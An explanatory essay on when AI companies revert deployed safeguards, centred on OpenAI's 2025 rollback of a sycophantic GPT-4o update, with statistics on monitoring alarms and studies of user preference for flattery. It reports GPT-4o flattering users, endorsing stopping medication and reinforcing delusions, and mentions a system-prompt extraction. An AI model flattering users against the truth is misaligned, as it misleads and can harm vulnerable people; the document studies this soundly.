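# When a deployed AI safeguard should be reverted and who decides

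## What it means to revert a deployed safeguard

AI companies keep changing their products after release. They retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each conversation (the system prompt), and adjust the filters on its inputs and outputs. A deployed safeguard is any part of the released product that exists to prevent harm, such as a habit of refusing that the company trained into the model, a line in the system prompt, a filter, or a rule about who may log in. Reverting a change, or rolling it back, means restoring the version or setting it replaced.

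Companies undo safety-relevant changes for two opposite reasons. Sometimes an update makes a model less safe, and the company withdraws it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had begun to flatter users and encourage their impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the episode. At other times a safeguard burdens users too much, and the company loosens or removes it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a narrower one two months later. "Revert" fits that case only loosely, because Anthropic had no earlier, milder filter to go back to.

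A filter can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). A stricter setting usually lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions a week, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest would stop 99 dangerous questions, along with about 20,000 harmless ones from students, patients and doctors. Relaxing the filter so that it wrongly blocks only 0.5 percent would allow about 15,000 more harmless questions to be answered each week. If this also lowered the catch rate to 95 percent, four more dangerous questions would get through each week.

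Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm four answers could do, and that is the hard part to estimate. The company also hears much more about wrongly blocked requests than about dangerous answers, because blocked customers complain, while someone who has obtained a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet.

### Where a safeguard sits, and how fast a company can undo it

Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, urged AI developers to adopt "defence in depth" from nuclear safety and computer security, which means using several layers of protection and not relying on any one alone. For Fable 5, Anthropic names classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Loosening one layer therefore leaves the others in place, though it can be hard to know how much protection each was providing.

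The deepest layer is trained behaviour, which is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Nobody can simply delete one unwanted behaviour from the weights, so in practice the company replaces the whole model with an earlier snapshot, a fixed version it has kept. For GPT-4o the swap took about 24 hours because OpenAI paced it to keep the service stable. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a snapshot of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover the o4-mini rollback in one sentence. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then merges them into a single update, so a rollback removes the good ones as well as the bad.

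A system prompt is plain text, so an edit can go out within hours. OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage and began replacing the model itself on Monday. Finding the line to delete can take much longer than deleting it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction limiting the length of answers, which the company added to its programming tool on 16 April 2026. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic had removed the instruction by 20 April. Anthropic had also lowered the default for how long the model thinks on 4 March, then reversed that change on 7 April in response to users' complaints. These changes harmed quality rather than safety, but a safeguard would be reverted in the same way. The two changes and a separate bug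 reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic struggled at first to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and flag the ones that may be harmful. Since they are separate from the main model, a company can replace one without retraining the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests too. It calls this band of requests a safety margin and can widen or narrow it. Teaching a classifier to draw finer distinctions takes longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier, ready in about two weeks, that blocked a newly reported trick but produced more false positives. The biology classifier took "several weeks", during which the company rewrote its written rules, collected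 comments from experts, produced new training data, retrained it and checked that it still caught what it should.

Routing sends some messages to a different model. OpenAI began testing such a system in September 2025 for sensitive and emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that it switches models message by message and only temporarily. Anthropic's version, the fallback, sends flagged requests to a less capable model. A company can redirect or remove a route without changing either model. In October 2025, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. Gizmodo reported that in December it also stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a stronger model, though that route served quality more than safety.

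Access rules determine who may use the model. They can be tightened quickly but take longer to relax. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone when a US government order took effect on 12 June 2026, and restored access on 1 July. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, defines a proper off-switch as four documented procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and shutting down the platform. It counts four vendors that offer this, all only in part.

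### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these remedies require the company, or a partner under contract, to run the model. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls that a developer has when it hosts a model but loses over each downloaded copy: monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. OpenAI's model card for the open-weight models it released in August 2025 acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain them to stop refusing, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. OpenAI can publish a better version, but people can still run the copies they already have.

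For open models, the decision therefore comes before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as itself a safeguard and describes opening access in stages so that developers can watch what happens at each one. A partial remedy remains after release, because large deployments mostly run on rented cloud computers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests that cloud providers could find and switch off a harmful copy even where the developer cannot. That would not reach a copy on somebody's own machine, and the paper sets open models aside because the restrictions it proposes are "largely unenforceable" for them.

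### The 2023 framework for "deployment corrections"

Their paper, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was the first detailed treatment of what a company should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of what it proposes also applies to lesser harms.

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available restrictions into five kinds. A company can restrict users, by blocking some of them or admitting only an approved list. It can limit frequency, such as the number of prompts per hour. It can cut capabilities or features, by filtering outputs, reducing how much text the model can take in at once, or no longer letting customers train it further. It can restrict uses, such as by prohibiting high-stakes applications. Finally, it can shut the model down, which ranges from taking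 it off the market to destroying it. They don't list rollback as a separate kind. They discuss it mainly as a stopgap for customers who would otherwise lose service, and warn that the company may have to withdraw the earlier model too if it might have the same fault.

The process has four stages. In preparation, the company works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns roles and arranges backups with customers who cannot do without the service. Monitoring and analysis means testing the live model, watching its use and sorting real alarms from false ones. Execution means containing the problem, which may be as simple as closing one account, and then repairing the underlying fault. Recovery and follow-up means deciding whether to restore service, sending customers notices and refunds, and reviewing why nobody caught the problem earlier. The paper recommends an "extremely high bar" for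 bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. It also recommends writing exceptions into service contracts, so that a promise of uninterrupted service does not push a company into restoring a dangerous model early.

Their most useful advice is to settle triggers and responses beforehand. Triggers should be concrete. In their example, the trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a benign agent by the same methods. The company then holds an emergency meeting and moves everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of model until it has dealt with the problem. Triggers should be easy to set off for mild steps but hard for drastic ones, because staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alarms as emergencies.

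The paper does not prescribe how to divide authority over these decisions, but it lists the choices. Some decisions have to be automatic, because once a user has received a pathogen design it is too late to deliberate. Several people may hold the power to stop a model, as at Toyota, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production. The plan may also be more or less binding on the company that wrote it. In one invented scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests during the night. By five in the morning, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system, and the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without asking them, because the written plan allows it.

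Another invented case is closer to an ordinary reversal. After a long period of safe use, and at customers' request, Company A raises the number of prompts its model will accept per hour, which looks sensible on the evidence available. Programs that run the model in a loop, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, now work, and start-ups build products on them. Then journalists reveal that political operatives have used such programs to destabilise a small country, and that a network of others has been stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers and tells users and the authorities. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding protections before it raises the limit again.

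Practice has been slow to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety frameworks, faults one for mentioning rollback and removal from the market without specifying what would trigger them. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still described responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and called for standard playbooks and for tools to restore "known-safe checkpoints". There is also little evidence on which responses work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) drew on 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents and had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions to an existing list of safety measures. But they recorded what the press reported, and did not check whether a company had carried out the response or it had helped.

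O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to be reluctant to withdraw a model, for several reasons. Withdrawal breaks the products that customers have built on the model, which damages the company's reputation, reduces its revenue and may send those customers to a competitor. If its contracts do not allow for withdrawal, the company may face legal claims. A less cautious rival can profit from the withdrawal, and an open model may soon match the withdrawn one, which makes the sacrifice look pointless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest clear contract terms, substitutes and credits for customers, and perhaps a mutual insurance pool, like those that shipowners run, to cover part of the loss when a member has to withdraw a model.

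### A simple rule, as an illustration

The trade-off fits in one line. Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, H the harm it does per day if it is, and T the number of days until a targeted fix is ready. Let B be the daily benefit that users lose if the change goes, and D the one-off disruption of taking it out. Leaving the change in place costs p·H a day on average. Reverting costs B a day, plus D once. So revert when

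p·H·T > B·T + D

If p = 0.3, H = 100, B = 10 and D = 60, in made-up units, keeping the safeguard causes an expected harm (pH) of 30 a day, while reverting it loses a benefit (B) of 10 a day. Reverting therefore has a net gain of 20 a day and takes three days to offset the disruption (D) of 60, so it is worthwhile only if the fix is more than three days away. If p is only 0.1, the expected harm equals the lost benefit, so reverting never offsets the disruption.

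If an emergency edit to the system prompt halves the harm, the daily saving from a full rollback falls to 5, and a rollback is worthwhile only if the fix is more than 12 days away. Disruption matters as much, since raising D from 60 to 200 in the original example moves the threshold from three days to ten. Disruption tends to grow as people come to depend on a product. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica three days before their makers pulled them, too short a time for anyone to have built much on either.

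The same inequality applies to loosening a filter if H is what wrongly blocked users lose each day and B is the protection the company gives up.

The rule leaves out what a company might learn by waiting. With the original numbers and a fix ten days away, reverting at once gains 140 on average. If one more day of observation would show for certain whether the change is harmful, waiting that day and reverting only if it is harmful gains 225. Evidence is rarely that conclusive, and the company can gather some of it from logs and tests after reverting. Waiting also exposes users to a day of possible harm, which is tolerable when the risk is clumsy answers but much less so when it is bad advice to someone in crisis.

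The rule also works poorly for very rare catastrophes. A daily chance of one in a million of a harm worth 10 million units adds only 10 a day to the sum, no more than the small convenience B in the example. If the true chance is one in 100,000, it adds 100 a day, but a few weeks of experience couldn't show which chance is correct. Averaging also treats an irreversible loss as if enough good days could make up for it. The pathogen trigger that O'Brien and colleagues propose avoids this averaging because a single demonstrated case sets it off.

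The decision also depends on whose losses are counted. The company feels lost revenue and angry customers directly, while much of the harm may fall on people who never used the product. If the company counts only a third of H, the expected harm in the example drops to 10 a day, equal to B, and reverting is never worthwhile, however far off the fix is. A reversal can also harm outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues warn that an abrupt shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries, and they want safety-critical customers to agree on a backup in advance, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

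## OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By the following Tuesday, it had withdrawn the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them against the truth or their own interests. OpenAI decided on its own authority both to launch the update and to withdraw it.

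### From launch to rollback

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. In that day's release notes, it mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" meant to make the model more proactive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They quote chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

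Complaints began at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Goldman (2025) writes in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that when she asked for comments on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal". Other replies endorsed harmful ideas, such as stopping medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

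OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to find the cause.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator says he extracted the system prompt before and after the change. According to Goldman, the earlier text told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the later one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned her that an instruction like this might teach a model to avoid only obvious flattery.

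OpenAI published two explanations of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post released as the rollback ended, attributed it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a much longer account of the training, the tests and the decision to launch, which Willison compared to the reports engineers write after a service outage.

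### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, engineers took a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

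The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user shows the model a weak business plan, and training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80 percent of the weight and user ratings carry the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. Suppose three separate changes each shift ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to user ratings. With any one change, the candid answer still wins by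 0.71 to 0.62, so an engineer who tests them one at a time sees nothing wrong. With all three, the main signal's weight falls to 50 percent and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. OpenAI is more tentative, saying that the various changes "may have played a part" and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on users' thumbs ratings before. Willison took the long post to mean that OpenAI was doing so for the first time, after collecting the ratings for a couple of years. In the short post, OpenAI describes them as an ordinary part of training.

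### Why no check stopped the launch

OpenAI put each candidate model through several kinds of check, including offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The April update's results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related matters such as emotional reliance. It hadn't yet turned any of this into a test that a new model had to pass. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

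OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but also covered the model's answers to questions about suicide or health. A sycophantic model may well harm the user it flatters, who has no malicious intent. OpenAI also tested for some misbehaviour by the model, such as deception and made-up facts, but used those results mainly to track progress. Only frontier models and risky new products underwent tests for catastrophic risks and deliberate attacks by testers.

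OpenAI next ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small random share of users and compare their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their usage with everyone else's. Engineers had made many versions of the April update, and the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety reached this stage. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and according to four employees, they were also more likely to come back to it daily.

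The A/B test measured whether users liked the updated model, which OpenAI had just trained to be liked using the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Random assignment makes an A/B test good at showing what an update causes, but a flattering update could easily pass this one, even though an update that annoyed users would have failed.

The remaining check was by people who try out each model by hand, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". By OpenAI's account, some of them felt that the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel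 to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of testers' subjective doubts alone, despite good evaluations and a good A/B test. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who decided, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. The testers had no formal power to stop the launch, because problems with the model's personality were not yet grounds for blocking one. OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences in August 2024, when it released a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer while admitting that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed.

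OpenAI should arguably have placed the burden of proof on launching the update rather than on delaying it. Under the previous section's rule, a rollback must be worth both the disruption it causes and the benefit users lose. Delaying a launch causes no disruption, because nobody depends on the update yet, and users lose only the benefit of having it a few days sooner. A doubt too weak to justify a rollback can therefore still justify a delay.

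### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback replaced HH with the version OpenAI had released in late March, which employees called GG. GG was sycophantic too, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when a company withdraws a model, the earlier one might share its fault, as GG did in a milder form.

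Warnings about ChatGPT's behaviour had begun in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human could and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company had no count of how often such exchanges occurred.

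The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Rolling back HH alone could have prevented few of these crises, because HH was in service for less than a week and the reporters describe people in crisis through the spring and summer. Case reports also don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In August 2025, OpenAI changed its default to GPT-5, a less validating model, and briefly removed GPT-4o altogether.

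Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, more than a year after the rollback. The subpoena covers records on sycophancy, child safety, health data, advertising and user retention.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

The two posts together contain more than a dozen promises, some overlapping. The main ones are below, along with what the company's release notes and the Times investigation show about each.

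| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as grounds for blocking a launch | Outsiders can hardly check this, since a blocked launch normally stays private |
| Give hands-on testers' judgement more weight | The same difficulty applies |
| Test new models for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI sped up work on such tests after April |
| Let volunteers try an "alpha" version before some launches | Release notes up to May 2026 mention none |
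| Let users choose among several personalities | Available by autumn 2025 |
| Explore "democratic" input into default behaviour | OpenAI used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec |
| Announce even subtle changes | The later section on disclosure takes this up |

In October 2025 OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It extended the guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing unfounded beliefs, and added a section discouraging behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

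Outside tests suggest that the models improved. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The measures on which HH had won its A/B test also included whether users came back daily.

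### Whether people prefer to be flattered

OpenAI had trusted its users' ratings, and researchers have since tested what such ratings reward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where members of a Reddit forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

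People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. But the replies distorted their judgment. In the live chats, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

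The study's design doesn't quite match OpenAI's situation. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). There was no balanced chatbot, and it would be surprising if people did not prefer support to condemnation.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) fills part of that gap. In one of its experiments, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice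 gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured both accuracy and approval for the unmodified GPT-5.4-mini and three variants made with system prompts. The objective variant had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it.

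| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The differences in satisfaction among the last three versions were not statistically significant. A company that used satisfaction to decide when to revert an update could thus make its model far more sycophantic, with accuracy under pressure falling from about 60 percent to 9, and see almost no change in satisfaction. If it then shipped the objective version as a remedy, satisfaction would drop by more than half a point, and the company might revert it. Naveed and Fain caution that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and that people may have disliked the objective version for its tone rather than for disagreeing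 with them. In a companion study, 198 people got feedback from one of the same chatbots on emails they were writing, and the quality of the finished emails hardly differed between chatbots.

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, some consulted one told to be more sycophantic, and others decided alone. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, favouring arguments for whatever the person was already inclined to do, but it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because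 it also passed on useful information. Of 249 researchers they surveyed beforehand, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's models, then levels off or falls. HH is harder to explain this way, because users in the A/B test preferred it even though GG was already sycophantic. They may have liked it for improvements such as better memory, but an A/B test of a bundled update can't separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of added sycophancy.

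### The o4-mini rollback and how an alarm works

OpenAI's next documented rollback, of an o4-mini snapshot on 6 June 2025, followed a rise in "content flags" rather than complaints. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of the model's replies. The flags were presumably marks that software puts on exchanges that may break the rules. OpenAI gave no flag rate or threshold and did not describe the test. Alarms of this kind follow standard statistics, however, so an invented example can show how they work.

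Suppose 0.5 percent of the old version's replies are flagged, and an update has raised the rate to 0.6 percent. The company gives each version to a random group of users and counts the flags in 10,000 replies from each. It can expect about 50 flags for the old version and 60 for the new one. But two groups with identical true rates would typically differ by about 10 flags by chance alone, so a gap of 10 would not show that the update raised the rate.

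Counting more replies helps, because a real difference grows in proportion to the number of replies and chance variation only with its square root. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of replies needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6 percent, n is about 86,000. The company can then expect 430 flags from the old version and 516 from the new one, and the alarm goes off when the gap exceeds about 60. Detecting half the rise, from 0.5 to 0.55 percent, takes nearly four times as many replies, about 330,000 in each group.

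A service like ChatGPT can easily reach that volume. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had received only one reply a week, ChatGPT would still have produced about 50,000 replies a minute, and a test group of 1 percent of users would have received more than 86,000 in three hours. But replies to the same person are not independent. Someone who asks for forbidden material fifty times can produce fifty flags, so counting users is safer than counting replies, though it takes longer.

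With very large samples, such as 10 million replies in each group, a rise of less than 0.01 percentage points would cross the threshold. The company therefore also has to decide how large a rise is worth acting on.

### Checking more than once

The 5 percent limit on false alarms holds only if the company checks the data once. A team monitoring a rollout checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to trigger a false alarm. If each check is done at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent with five evenly spaced checks and about 19 percent with ten. Five checks on separate samples would give 23 percent, but the chance is lower here because each check reuses the data from earlier ones.

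Watching many measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing 20 unrelated measures once each, at the 5 percent level, gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data by setting a stricter threshold at each look, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. With five planned looks, the company can use a significance level of about 1.6 percent at each. To keep its 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the flag rate from 0.5 to 0.6 percent, it must be ready to collect up to 106,000 replies in each group, about 23 percent more than it would need with a single look. However, it can stop early if the rise is large. If the flag rate had doubled to 1 percent, the test would almost certainly detect the increase at the first look, after about 21,000 replies in each group.

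Another kind of sequential test lets the company check the results after every reply. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each flagged reply multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, because a flag is 1.2 times as likely at a rate of 0.6 percent as at 0.5 percent. Each unflagged reply multiplies it by 99.4/99.5, which lowers it slightly. If the true rate is still 0.5 percent, the two effects cancel on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the company watches. If the rate has risen to 0.6 percent, the score reaches 20 after roughly 32,000 replies on average. The number is this low partly because the test treats the old rate as known and needs no comparison group.

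The evidence needed to trigger an alarm depends on what the alarm does. If it only pauses a rollout while someone reads a sample of the flagged replies, a false alarm does little harm, and the company can accept a 10 or 20 percent chance of one. Automatically withdrawing the update from every user requires stronger evidence.

### Harm that no flag counts

None of this would have caught HH unless the flags covered flattery, because a filter for violent or sexual content would not mark a reply that praises a foolish business plan. The flag rate would stay at 0.5 percent even with a larger sample or a better test. OpenAI had to rely on its testers' unease before launch and on public complaints afterwards. Complaints work best when the fault is easy to see and mock. People who believed that ChatGPT had revealed the secrets of the universe to them wrote to Altman to share their discovery, not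 to complain.

The company can add the missing measure by having software label a random sample of conversations for sycophancy or distress. OpenAI did something similar after the release of GPT-5, when it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. By the formula above, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users in each group to detect a doubling of that rate, even if the software labelled every conversation correctly. OpenAI describes its pre-launch A/B tests as "small scale" and does not give their size.

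Some harm also takes longer to appear than a test usually lasts. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 other people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may be a symptom of loneliness rather than its cause, but the finding still gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely at HH when the A/B test showed that people were coming back to it more often. The company counted that result in the update's favour.

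## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model whose April update it had rolled back for sycophancy, with GPT-5. After a day of protest, it promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, but in February 2026 it permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT. By then, some people had built their work around GPT-4o and others considered it a friend. Critics and defenders of the model still disagree about whether such dependence is a reason to keep a model or to remove it.

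### One day in August 2025

Before GPT-5, paying customers chose a model from a menu. Many never changed the default, GPT-4o, so they missed the stronger models. GPT-5 came with an automatic switch that picked a model for each request. When an account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and seven other models, and its old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers had no notice period. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) kept the old ones.

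Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from people who had lost a working routine and from others who had lost something more personal. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, the automatic switch between models also broke and sent requests to the wrong ones, so some of the early anger at GPT-5 was about a bug.

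Around noon Pacific time on 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August it was back in the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake.

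OpenAI treated the removal and return of GPT-4o as a product decision, though it also had safety implications. Three days before launching GPT-5, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later in August, it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Restoring GPT-4o therefore gave people back a model that OpenAI considered weaker in this respect. Access depended on whether users paid, which has little to do with how vulnerable they were.

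### Routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o

On 2 September, OpenAI announced that, "regardless of which model a person first selected", it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. A user who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive an answer from a different model partway through a conversation. Turley publicly confirmed the switching on 27 September.

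On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts and began sending these conversations to it instead of the slower reasoning model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

This changed little for people who valued GPT-4o mainly as a tool, but those who turned to it when they were upset lost access to it in the conversations where they most wanted it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o and found 27,560 that made a specific demand. Of these, 21 percent called for an end to interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that covers routing, safety mechanisms and changed settings. In these posts, users more often complained that the substitute was inadequate (39 percent)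 or said they preferred GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers (30 percent) than appealed to their rights as users (15 percent).

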